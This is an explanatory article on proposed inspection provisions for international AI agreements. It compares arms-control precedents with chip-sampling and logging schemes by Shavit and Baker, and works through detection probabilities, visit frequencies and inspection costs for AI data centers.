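# Routine Visits and Resident Inspectors in Proposals for Verifying AI Agreements

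## What an inspection provision has to settle

An inspection provision is the part of an international agreement that lets outsiders enter a site and check that its operator follows the rules. The inspectors may come from the other party or from a common agency. Treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons contain many such provisions, and since 2023 researchers and campaign groups have drafted similar ones for AI. Most of these drafts concern the large data centers where companies build and run AI models.

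As of early October 2026, no AI agreement with on-site inspection is in force, and every AI inspection provision published so far is a proposal. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 comparison of inspection rules in arms control treaties, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari refer to a "future" AI treaty and leave aside whether the United States and China could ever agree on one.

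### Why the drafts start from data centers

A limit in a treaty is of little use unless outsiders can tell whether a country exceeds it. A limit on code or trained models would be hard to check because anyone with access can copy them onto a disk. Chips are easier to track. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit. It calls verification practical because AI chips are expensive and specialized, and because frontier development (work on the most capable models) takes thousands of them.

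Thousands of chips need a building, cooling and a great deal of electricity, so Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list satellite images, infrared images and power readings among the ways to find a data center from a distance. They also note that an operator could hide one by putting it underground, pumping its waste heat into a large body of water, or building it inside a power plant. Visiting the sites a state has reported does not find the ones it has left out, so an agreement needs another way to find those.

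The drafts often state their limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), the number of arithmetic steps in a training run. Training creates or changes a model, while inference runs an existing one, for instance to answer a user's question. Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, and the MIRI draft would prohibit new training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

FLOP measures computing work done, and drafters measure the capacity to do that work in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a data-center chip that Nvidia announced in 2022, so a chip that computes twice as fast counts as two. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that rate, a thousand H100s need about 290 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and ten thousand need about 29 days.

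The same chips can do training and inference, so an inspector who counts them learns how much computing a site could do but must still find out what it did. The first question for monitoring in the MIRI draft is whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. Methods of answering it are generally called chip-use verification.

### Kinds of inspection

A declared data center is a site that holds AI chips and that a state has reported to the other parties or to an inspection body. A routine inspection is a visit to such a site that doesn't require suspicion of a breach. A challenge inspection is a visit requested because someone suspects a breach, and it may target a declared or an undeclared site. Existing regimes use finer categories. For example, the US regulation in NRC's *IAEA inspections* distinguishes ad hoc, routine and special inspections of nuclear facilities, as well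 as complementary access.

Challenge inspections are politically much harder to use than routine visits, because a challenge usually amounts to an accusation and a routine visit requires none. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have historically not used their challenge rights when a great power backed the suspected violator.

A second distinction is between resident inspectors and continuous on-site verification. A resident inspector is a person whom the inspecting side stations at a site permanently or for long periods. Continuous on-site verification means uninterrupted monitoring at the site by people, installed equipment or both. A site can have one without the other, since cameras can record day and night where no inspector is stationed, and a resident inspector may work only during the day.

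### Three precedents

AI proposals, the MIRI draft most of all, draw on three older arrangements. One comes from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Each side could keep up to 30 resident inspectors at the gates of one plant on the other's territory. The Americans went to Votkinsk because the Soviets were still assembling the SS-25 there, a permitted missile whose first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20. The Soviets went to a former rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah, for reciprocity. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official US history that the Federation of American Scientists hosts, the inspectors could watch the gates around the clock and patrol the perimeter, but they could not enter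 the plant. At Votkinsk they could weigh, measure and image outgoing railcars large enough to hide a banned missile. INF monitoring ended at both posts on May 31, 2001, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The treaty lapsed on August 2, 2019, after the US withdrawal, according to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*.

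The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), by contrast, sends inspectors on visits and relies on equipment between them. Its system, called safeguards, checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful use. Cameras and radiation detectors record long operations such as refuelling a reactor, which can take weeks. The IAEA either receives the data in real time or has inspectors review them on site. Inspectors also check metal seals on doors and cranes. If a seal is intact, they can be certain that nobody moved the door or crane while they were away, according to the IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards*. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

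The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has posted resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. Each operating plant has at least two, and in late 2022 there were about 150 in all, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. They visit control rooms, read operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and hear safety concerns from employees. According to an archived NRC description, they live nearby and work from offices at the plant during regular business hours and some evenings and weekends. To protect their independence, the NRC discourages them from attending social activities with plant staff and limits them to seven years at any one site. In March 2026 it adopted changes that cut baseline inspection hours by an estimated 38 percent, but it kept the two-resident minimum and reduced visits by regional teams instead (NRC 2026). The arrangement has an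 obvious weakness as a model for a treaty, because the NRC licenses the plants it inspects and no state has that kind of authority over another's data centers.

### Five choices

A provision for routine inspection has to specify how often inspectors come, how much notice they give, whether what they examine is chosen at random, how long they stay and what they may see. Wasil and colleagues want verification to be very likely to reveal a breach, and to do so before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. An operator who expects to be caught may decide not to cheat, so inspection can also deter breaches. Making detection earlier or more reliable takes up the inspected party's staff time, interrupts its work or exposes its secrets.

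The frequency of visits determines how long a breach can continue before an inspector arrives. By the arithmetic above, ten thousand H100s could finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a month, so an inspector who came once a year could miss it unless the run left a trace. More frequent visits leave less time for a breach between inspections, but they require more inspectors and escorts and cause more disturbance.

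It also matters whether the number of inspections applies to a site or to a country. Apart from the posts at factory gates, the INF Treaty gave each side a yearly quota of short-notice inspections across the other's missile bases and support facilities. The text in the US State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* sets the quota at 20 for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five. The comparable IAEA figure is a count of completed work rather than a quota. In 2024 the IAEA performed more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, an average of a little over two each. A national quota can leave a given site unvisited for years, but it may still deter violations there if the operator cannot predict which site will be inspected next.

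Notice is the time between announcing an inspection and gaining access, and the INF negotiators split it into stages. The inspecting side announced its team at least 16 hours before landing, but named the site only four to 24 hours after the team had arrived in the country. The host then had one hour to stop any missile or launcher from leaving that site, and nine hours to bring the inspectors there. The government therefore had most of a day's warning, or more, while the base had a few hours. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement is more relaxed. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a teaching resource, reproduces the clause, which requires at least 24 hours' notice for some routine inspections and a week for all others.

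The value of short notice depends on what the operator would need to hide. Removing several thousand chips from a hall is a big job that requires trucks and technicians, while stopping a training run and deleting its files could take minutes. A day's warning may therefore be short enough to expose undeclared hardware but still give an operator ample time to hide an undeclared workload. An AI agreement that copied the INF timetable would have this problem. Shorter notice also burdens honest operators, who must have escorts ready all year and get less time to conceal secrets unrelated to the agreement.

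Random selection lets a few checks deter concealment across many objects, because the operator has to act as though the next check might fall on whatever he wants to hide. The date, the site or the individual chips can be chosen at random. At Votkinsk, American inspectors could pick a missile at random eight times a year and have its canister opened, which the FAS history describes as a deterrent against hiding an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister. The model safeguards agreement also lists random sampling among the ways the IAEA should keep its work cost-effective. In a 2023 proposal, Yonadav Shavit used probability to work out how many chips an inspector would have to sample.

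A random draw lets the host keep most objects closed. But the host cannot steer inspectors away from an awkward room or a sensitive customer, and it must be ready to open any object. The method also depends on a complete list, because inspectors cannot select a chip that is not on it.

Inspectors' stays can range from a few hours to permanent residence. Short-notice visits under the INF Treaty lasted up to 24 hours, could be extended by eight, and involved no more than ten inspectors. The permanent posts covered the time between visits and required many practical arrangements. The inspecting side could put up three buildings outside the site's fence, with a combined floor space of 150 square meters, for its headquarters and data center, and a storage building of up to 500 square meters. It paid for its inspectors' stay. Off-duty inspectors could travel within 50 kilometers of the site if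 their escorts agreed.

Inspectors on site can notice things that nobody thought to put on a checklist, and the NRC values its residents partly because they give the first assessment when something goes wrong. When the inspectors work for a foreign government, their closeness worries the host, which has to assume that some of them are collecting intelligence. Cameras and seals reduce the number of foreigners on site, but the host then has to accept devices that it may not tamper with, and the inspecting side has to trust that nobody has tampered with them. Even a long presence does not guarantee knowledge, since the Americans could stay at Votkinsk for 13 years without the right to enter the assembly halls.

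An inspection provision has to settle what inspectors may open, measure, read, copy and ask once inside. Under the INF Treaty, access depended mostly on size. Inspectors on a short-notice visit could look inside a building, container or vehicle if it was big enough to hold a banned item, but had to examine anything smaller from the outside. They could not use cameras themselves, so their escorts took photographs on request. These rules are an early form of managed access, in which agreed limits on what inspectors may see or take away protect secrets unrelated to compliance.

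A forbidden training run and a permitted one can use the same racks and power supply. They differ in their software and data, which may also contain companies' trade secrets and customers' information. An inspector who may only walk the aisles can count chips and check cables, but can't examine the software or data. Wasil and colleagues think inspections could probably detect an unauthorized training run only if the chips logged their own activity in some form.

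A log of this kind is one example of a retained record, which is evidence of past chip use that a later inspection can examine. If the record is complete and the operator cannot falsify it, an inspector who visits twice a year can still check the months in between, and a day's notice gives the operator little chance to hide violations. Without such a record, the same assurance requires more frequent visits, or people and instruments permanently on site.

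## Random sampling of chips: Shavit's 2023 proposal

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit designed a record for AI chips to keep and calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine to use it. Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained with about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP and published in 2022. Shavit wanted inspectors to find out, without seeing the operator's models or data, whether large training runs had broken an agreed rule.

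Shavit assumes that the chips' operator would cheat, but only if it could still appear to comply. The operator may be a company supervised by its own government or a state that has signed an agreement, and it may employ skilled hackers. In Shavit's scheme, the chips save traces of the models they train, the operator keeps a full record of each training run, and governments track who owns each chip. Inspectors would choose individual chips by serial number, unlike INF inspectors, who chose a missile base to visit.

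### What the chips record

A neural network consists largely of numbers called weights, which training adjusts step by step. A large model's weights do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split them across many chips, each holding an up-to-date piece. Shavit proposes that each chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware, occasionally copy its piece. A different training run is extremely unlikely to produce the same values, so the copy serves as a fingerprint of the run.

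At random moments the firmware briefly freezes the chip and sends the weights to the chip's host computer, which saves them in storage that the operator controls. The timing is random because an operator that knew the schedule could load fake weights just before each copy. The firmware also computes a hash of the copy, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the data. It either stores the hash in chip memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. If it uses the server, the chip can't resume work until the server confirms receipt.

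The weights stay with the operator, and the inspectors see only the hash at first. If they later ask for the weights, the operator can't substitute different ones. In Shavit's worked example, each chip saves an average of one snapshot every ten days. He wants the rate as low as possible because when one chip saves a snapshot, every other chip in a synchronized run may have to wait.

The firmware also has to find the weights, which different programs keep in different parts of memory. Shavit suggests logging the program along with the memory so that inspectors can later work out where the weights were. The firmware can't easily distinguish training from climate models and other scientific work that runs on the same chips. Shavit has no reliable test for this, and until someone finds one, he would exempt some chips from logging. His guarantee would then cover only the chips that the operator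 lets inspectors monitor. This is a serious gap in a treaty between rivals, since a state that meant to cheat would do so on the exempt chips.

### Which chips the inspectors examine

Random selection requires a complete list of chips, so Shavit proposes a directory of chip owners that begins at the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips at 14 nanometers or finer, which efficient training chips require. An international group of governments would monitor production at these plants, follow the chips through cutting and packaging, and record each chip's final owner under its unique ID. If chips went missing on the way, the last holder would be responsible. Someone would have to update the directory whenever an owner resold or damaged a chip, and the loss of a large number of chips would lead to an investigation.

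The inspections also test the directory. The operator has to produce the exact chip that the inspectors have drawn, which it can't do if it has secretly sold that chip. The inspectors check the serial number, then read the hashes from the log, then look for signs of tampering with the logging mechanism.

All of this can happen away from the data center. Operators could ship the servers to a neutral site after removing storage and other sensitive parts, and Shavit expects security-conscious operators to prefer this to letting inspectors in. An agreement could therefore adopt his scheme with very few routine visits or, in principle, none.

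Shavit sets no notice period and does not propose resident inspectors. The hash is already on the chip when inspectors arrive, but advance notice would still help an operator that had run its chips without the logging firmware, because it could install the firmware shortly before the inspection. To prevent this, Shavit suggests that chips prove remotely, at an earlier date, that they have the right firmware.

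### How large the sample must be

Suppose that a share *p* of an operator's chips took part in a breach and hold evidence of it. A randomly chosen chip is free of evidence with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent draws all miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The sample therefore includes at least one incriminating chip with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For a 95 percent chance of detection, inspectors need to sample 299 chips if 1 percent took part in the training run, or 29 if 10 percent did. These figures are separate calculations, not Shavit's. The total number of chips hardly matters if the share stays the same, so at 1 percent a sample of 299 is enough whether the operator has a hundred thousand chips or ten million. But a training run of a given size uses a smaller share of a larger stock, so inspectors need a larger sample.

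Shavit's formula applies the same rule, but it counts a chip only if it saved a snapshot during the run. Suppose that *k* of the operator's *C* chips took part, that each saves *f* snapshots a day on average, and that inspectors sample in rounds of *m* days. In slightly simplified notation, the share of chips with evidence is then at least

*p* = (*k*/*C*) × (1 − e^(−*fm*)).

The second factor is the probability that a participating chip saved at least one snapshot in a round. At 0.1 snapshots a day and 30 days a round, this probability is 95 percent, so even this low logging rate leaves few participating chips without a snapshot. If a run lasts several rounds, the inspectors spread the *n* draws across those rounds.

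The table shows Shavit's estimates of how many chips inspectors would have to sample each year for a 90 percent chance of catching a training run within 30 days of its end. The estimates are for H100s working at full speed and a run spread over a year. The last three runs are projections for larger models.

| Training run | FLOP | H100s needed for a one-year run | Samples a year, 1,000 chips owned | Samples a year, 100,000 chips owned | Samples a year, 10 million chips owned |
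|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10²³ | 19 | 132 | 13,300 | 1.33 million |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 82 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla-1T | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| Chinchilla-10T | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 412,000 | – | – | 58 |

These numbers apply to runs that reach at least twice the limit. A snapshot taken before a run reaches the limit doesn't prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped training there. To catch a run at the limit, inspectors would have to set their threshold at half the limit and take about twice as many samples.

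Shavit also estimated the staff for a worldwide regime. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need about 232,000 samples a year to catch a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The 1,000 figure is a guess, which he considers more plausible if operators bring the chips to a central location.

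Ten million chips was more than five times the world's stock in 2022, but production has grown quickly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-center GPUs in 2023. Lower compute limits also require more samples. Under Shavit's formula, the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would require about 760,000 samples a year for ten million H100s, or some 760 inspectors at his rate of about 1,000 samples each.

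An operator might try to avoid detection by using fewer chips for longer. Each round of sampling is then less likely to hit one of them, but there are more rounds, and Shavit finds that even making a run 100 times as long lowers the probability of detection by less than 5 percent. Using more chips for a shorter time doesn't help either. The total chip-hours stay the same and the chips save about as many snapshots, but these are spread over more chips, so a random draw is at least as likely to find one.

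Splitting the run among several companies is a better strategy, because each would use only a small share of its chips and an audit of one company could easily miss them. A government could force its companies to do this. Shavit proposes sampling all operators' chips together, as if one owner held the world's stock, but concedes that this is probably feasible only for the largest runs.

### Comparing the records with declared training

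Inspectors can do little with a hash from a chip until they know which training run it came from. Shavit requires the operator to keep a transcript of each run, containing the run's settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints (copies of the whole model saved during training). For every snapshot on a sampled chip, the operator must supply hashes of a transcript of the training that produced it. Small runs need transcripts too, because inspectors can't tell from a piece of a model how large the run was.

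The check takes place on a trusted cluster, a set of computers that both sides accept, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The operator loads the actual transcript, and the cluster confirms that it matches the hashes. The cluster then repeats only part of the training, since repeating all of it would take as much computation as the original run. Starting from one checkpoint, it trains on the declared data for the declared number of steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint or with the snapshot from the chip. The inspectors learn only whether the operator passed. They can then have the cluster test whether the run obeyed the rules, for example by measuring the model's performance on agreed benchmarks.

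Inspectors can't require this recomputation to match exactly, because tiny variations in the hardware make two runs of the same program diverge. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) likewise notes that outsiders can't detect tampering by recomputing a trained model and comparing hashes. Inspectors have to accept results within some distance of the declared ones, and a forger can try to exploit that tolerance.

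The method comes from proof-of-learning, a technique that Hengrui Jia and colleagues published in 2021 for showing who trained a model. Shavit's problem is harder because the operator knows the true transcript and, to hide a forbidden run, might spend more on the forgery than on the training itself. He defines a good protocol by two time limits. Inspectors must be able to finish their check within the first, and any method of forgery that takes less time than the second must have at most a small chance of passing. He leaves finding a protocol that provably meets this standard to future research.

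He does suggest ways to make forgery harder. Operators would have to start every run from weights produced by a known random-number generator, so they couldn't pass off the second half of a long run as a new, short one. They could also commit to their settings and data before training, when they don't yet know what the snapshots will contain. It isn't obvious how to extend this to reinforcement learning, where much of the data arises during the run. And inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does.

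Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tested defenses of this kind. One relies on models' tendency to temporarily overfit recently seen data, which lets inspectors check whether a checkpoint shows traces of the data that supposedly came just before it. In their experiments, the tests caught a wide variety of attacks, including all known attacks on proof-of-learning. The results are encouraging but provide limited evidence about attacks nobody has thought of yet. Baker and colleagues describe an attack in which the training program itself could overwrite the weights with values prepared in advance instead of learning them. They think the existing defenses might defeat it but may need additions. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (October 2026) still assumes that declared work really ran and leaves the checking to other methods.

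### How often inspectors have to come

Shavit specifies a sample size and a deadline for detection but no schedule of visits. How often an agreement needs visits depends on how long evidence of a breach lasts. Like the earlier calculation, the one below does not come from his paper.

Suppose that visits come at random times, independently of one another, and average *r* a year, and that evidence of a breach remains visible for *T* years. Divide that period into *N* short intervals, each with a probability of *rT*/*N* of containing a visit. The probability that all of them pass without one is (1 − *rT*/*N*)ᴺ, which approaches e^(−*rT*) as the intervals get shorter. At least one visit therefore falls within the period with probability

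1 − e^(−*rT*).

A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 10,000 H100s could finish in about 28 hours. An H100 can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit formats and twice that in the 8-bit format FP8. Baker and colleagues report that training commonly achieves around 50 percent of a chip's theoretical maximum, so 10,000 chips using FP8 would perform 10¹⁹ useful operations a second. If the run leaves no trace, an inspector would have to arrive during those 28 hours to detect it.

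| Average number of visits | Evidence lasts 28 hours | Evidence lasts 7 days | Evidence lasts 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a year | 0.3% | 2% | 22% |
| One a month | 4% | 21% | 95% |
| One a week | 15% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| One a day | 69% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Without a record, monthly visits would almost always miss the run, and daily visits would miss it nearly a third of the time. With a record that survives for 90 days, monthly visits would catch it about 95 percent of the time. In the slower 16-bit format and at 40 percent of the maximum, the run would take almost three days, but without a record monthly visits would catch it only 9 percent of the time.

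The most important assumption is that the record is genuine and that the inspectors examine it. The percentages are also correct only if the record covers the breach, an inspector who sees the evidence recognizes it, and the operator can't predict the visits. The figures in the 28-hour column are upper limits because they are calculated as if visits came without notice.

Inspectors who check only a sample of the chips will sometimes miss evidence that is there. If each visit finds it with probability *d*, the formula becomes 1 − e^(−*rdT*). With monthly visits and a 90-day record, a 95 percent chance per visit lowers the overall chance of detection only from 95 to 94 percent. At Shavit's rate of logging, about 11 percent of the 10,000 chips would save a snapshot during the 28 hours. If the operator owned 100,000 chips, about 1.1 percent of them would hold evidence, and a sample of about 270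 would have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

For 95 percent detection, *rT* must be about 3, which means an average of three visits during the lifetime of the evidence. A record that lasts a year requires three visits a year. Evidence that disappears after 28 hours requires about 945 visits a year, or more than two a day, and it would be simpler to station someone at the site or install monitoring equipment. Visits can be infrequent only if there are trustworthy records of what happened between them.

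A durable record also makes surprise visits less important. If evidence lasts 90 days, an inspector who comes on the first of every month will always arrive in time, whereas visits at completely random times will sometimes be more than 90 days apart. A published schedule is useless against a run that leaves no trace, since the operator can start it the day after a visit. The choice of chips should be random in either case.

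But keeping records for months takes a lot of storage. The hash is tiny, but the operator must also keep the transcript behind it until the inspectors have finished, and a single checkpoint can take up terabytes. Shavit names no retention period, though he wants inspections to reveal breaches from the past few months. Operators have more reason to delete records if an agreement also covers inference, because the records then include what users typed. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting storage to "perhaps days" as one way to protect such data. If operators deleted the necessary evidence after a week, monthly visits would catch only about one breach in five.

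### Whether the hardware can keep an honest record

Shavit writes that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip, such as its owner, can eventually defeat its protections, so he wants people to examine chips as well as collect reports over a network. He relies on most physical attacks damaging the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide, especially if it has tamper-evident packaging. The scheme also needs chips that run only approved firmware, block a return to older versions that lack logging, and protect the secret keys used to sign their records.

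Some attacks leave no physical damage. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020. An operator who stole a chip's key in a similar way could forge the log and present an undamaged chip. States also face the risk that a rival's own companies, which may design the chips and write the firmware, could build in a way to switch off logging. Shavit recommends open designs that others can check for such backdoors, but considers a complete defense against supply-chain attacks beyond the scope of his paper.

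Parts of what Shavit asks for exist in 2026. Many chips have secure boot, which is supposed to let them start only with approved software, and Nvidia, Huawei and Google are among the companies that have built or announced Confidential Computing, which protects data while a chip processes it. In their 2025 study, Baker and colleagues judged that such features were unlikely to be robust in the current and next generation of AI chips. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimated that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

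The complete logging system does not appear to exist on any commercial chip. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes full chip-based governance as not yet available for most hardware. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), current chips lack proposed mechanisms such as location verification, and owners can't add them later unless the right firmware is already there. Even if new chips had them, an evader could combine registered chips with older, unregistered ones to push a run over the limit unnoticed. Other designs keep the record outside the chip. For instance, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and timestamping all traffic into and out of the data center.

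## Inspections modeled on arms control: Baker 2023 and Wasil and colleagues 2024

Shavit's sampling works only if the list of chips is complete and the chips on it still have a working log. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker worked out how inspectors could check both. He used methods already applied to nuclear fuel and missiles because their history shows what governments have been willing to accept. He describes his inspection system as hypothetical and does not recommend it as policy. Baker did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI, and he later led the 2025 study by Baker and colleagues.

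Baker's hypothetical agreement gives each state three duties. The state must ensure that every cutting-edge AI chip on its territory has certain features, including a unique identifier. It must report these chips, and the machines that make them, to an international organization and keep its reports current. It must also keep data-center chips in factories, data centers, storage sites or plants that destroy old chips, except for limited periods in transit. Inspectors check whether many chips are in unreported places, or are in reported places but lack the required features.

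### What inspectors would check at a data center

Baker describes one kind of visit to check whether chips have left a site. Inspectors use Shavit's test, asking the operator to produce randomly chosen chips. An operator might claim that a missing chip had just gone to another site, so Baker suggests requiring sites to hold chips for a minimum time before shipping them on. The idea comes from the IAEA, which requires some plants to declare deliveries and keep the material long enough for inspectors to see it.

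On a second kind of visit, inspectors look for chips that are on site but not on the list. They count the chips in the server rooms and read the identifiers of some of them. They also search rooms that supposedly hold no chips and compare the building with its declared floor plan. Meanwhile, other inspectors watch the exits, because staff could wheel chips out of one room while the team is in another. Searching the rest of the site matters because Iraq ran part of its secret nuclear program in buildings next to those the IAEA was inspecting.

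Tampering inspections also use a random sample of chips, but the inspectors check that nobody has altered them. Baker doesn't explain how they would test a chip, how long the test would take or whether the operator would have to remove the chip from its server. He says researchers still have to develop secure and affordable test methods. An agreement on training needs these tests because inspectors on the other two kinds of visit would find a chip present and correctly listed even if the operator had disabled its log.

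Inspectors could combine these checks in one visit, much as New START, the 2010 US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, merged its predecessor's many inspection types into two. Between visits, Baker would rely on video cameras. He would station resident inspectors only at chip factories and perhaps at their most important suppliers, not at data centers. These inspectors would watch the gates, as the Americans did at Votkinsk.

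Baker doesn't say how often inspectors should visit, but he does report how the IAEA decides. It tries to inspect often enough to notice missing material before anyone could finish a weapon with it, which usually means every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. An equivalent rule for stolen chips would make the interval no longer than the total time needed to move them, install them and complete a forbidden training run. If ten thousand H100s took two months to install and one month to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, inspections every three months would be just frequent enough. But an operator who breaks the rules with chips at a declared site has nothing to move or install, so without a log the interval could be no longer than the training run. Critics say faster enrichment technology has made the IAEA's intervals outdated, and faster chips would do the same to any fixed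 schedule for data centers.

### The cost estimate

In an appendix, Baker compares the burden of inspecting AI chips with that of IAEA inspections. He uses three measures and counts costs as "roughly similar" if they are less than ten times as large. He doesn't give the number of visits per site or the price per visit, so his figures can't be used to work out a budget.

| Measure, per year | IAEA | AI chips |
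|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 2,900 | No total; 100 to 1,000 large data centers, plus chip factories |
| Items examined | 25,000 seals and about 140,000 other items | 58,000 to 580,000 chips |
| Share of world output lost to interruptions | 0.002% | 0.006% |

The IAEA carried out 2,900 inspections in 2019 and the same number in 2020. That many inspections a year would allow 2.9 visits to each of 1,000 data centers, or 29 to each of 100. Baker expected far fewer than 1,000 data centers to have cutting-edge AI chips. He found that the leading chipmakers each reported fewer than 20 modern factories, so factories would add little to the number of sites to inspect. He thought that if data centers multiplied, governments could limit how many they authorized.

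Baker puts the IAEA's 2022 verification budget at about $150 million, which works out to about $50,000 for each of roughly 3,000 inspections. That average presumably covers laboratories and analysts as well as inspectors. IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 days at nuclear sites in 2023 for more than 3,000 verifications, or between four and five days each, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

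For the number of items, Baker assumes that the IAEA takes a full inventory at 80 percent of 700 facilities and examines 250 items at each, which makes 140,000. For chips he uses a formula close to Shavit's. If a violation requires *M* of the world's *N* chips for a year, and inspectors want to catch it with probability *p*, the number of chips they must examine each year is

*F* × log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *M*/*N*),

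where *F* is the number of sampling rounds a year. He sets *p* at 90 percent, which is about what the IAEA aims for with the most sensitive nuclear material. He also assumes 2.5 billion chips, deliberately far more than existed, and a violation that needs 10,000 to 100,000 of them. He doesn't state his value for *F*, but his results come out only if it is one. A single round of sampling a year is therefore the nearest thing to an inspection frequency for AI in his study. Even his higher figure of 580,000 chips is only about 3.5 times the number of items that he attributes to the IAEA.

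Baker first estimates the output lost to inspections in nuclear power, which he puts at 0.4 percent of the world economy. If inspections stop each plant for two days a year, the loss is 0.002 percent of world output. For AI, inspectors would have to examine 0.023 percent of all chips each year to detect a violation involving 10,000 chips. Baker supposes that examining one chip puts 100 out of use for a day, and he treats AI chips as if they produced all of world output. The loss is then 0.023 percent × 100/365, or 0.006 percent. The total number of chips does not affect this result, because the number inspected grows in proportion to it.

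He warns that the approximations are extremely rough. The figure of 100 idle chips is a guess, and it would be far too low if removing one chip halted a training run on tens of thousands of others. The estimate also covers only chip inspections, not the cost of adding logs to the chips or of the computing needed to check a log against a declared training run.

### The estimate with 2026 numbers

The number of large data centers has since passed the top of Baker's range. Big cloud and internet companies operated 1,360 at the end of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity*. Synergy had counted 1,136 a year earlier (*Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136*, 2025). In August 2026 it knew of another 915 being planned, built or fitted out (*US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking*, 2026). These figures differ from the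 number of AI sites because some of the buildings may hold few or no AI chips, and other companies and governments own AI chips too.

The table applies the IAEA's 2,900 inspections to these counts and shows what monthly visits would require. The last row assumes that companies build all 915 planned sites and close none.

| Large data centers | Visits per site from 2,900 inspections | Inspections needed for monthly visits | Multiple of 2,900 |
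|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (Baker's low figure) | 29 | 1,200 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 (Baker's high figure) | 2.9 | 12,000 | 4.1 |
| 1,360 (end of 2025) | 2.1 | 16,320 | 5.6 |
| 2,275 (with planned sites) | 1.3 | 27,300 | 9.4 |

Baker's conclusion that the burden is less than ten times the IAEA's therefore still holds if visits are monthly, though barely once the planned sites open. At $50,000 a visit, monthly inspections of the 1,360 sites would cost about $820 million a year. Visiting those sites weekly would require 24 times as many inspections as the IAEA carries out. The IAEA's annual total has hardly changed. It was 2,843 in 2017 and 3,011 in 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*, and a little over 3,000 in 2024.

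Data centers are also getting bigger. The number of sites grew by 20 percent in 2025, while Synergy Research Group reports that their capacity grew by 36 percent in the year to August 2026. A visit to a larger site probably takes longer, so counting visits understates the growth in inspectors' work.

Unlike the site counts, the number of chips is below what Baker assumed. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the world's AI chips amounted to just over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. That is less than 1 percent of his 2.5 billion. If each H100-equivalent counts as one chip, his formula now requires about 350 to 3,500 samples a year. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity, estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, and at that rate it would pass 2.5 billion during 2030.

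The result depends much more on how small a violation inspectors must catch. Ten thousand H100s running at full speed for a year perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The MIRI draft's limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, which 32 H100s could reach in a year. With *M* at 32, inspectors would have to examine about 7 percent of all chips annually, or 1.1 million of today's 15 million. If each examination idled 100 chips for a day, the world would lose about 2 percent of its AI computing, though inspectors could reduce this by examining neighboring chips together. Baker limits his claim to highly compute-intensive development, and his numbers support it only for rules on very large runs.

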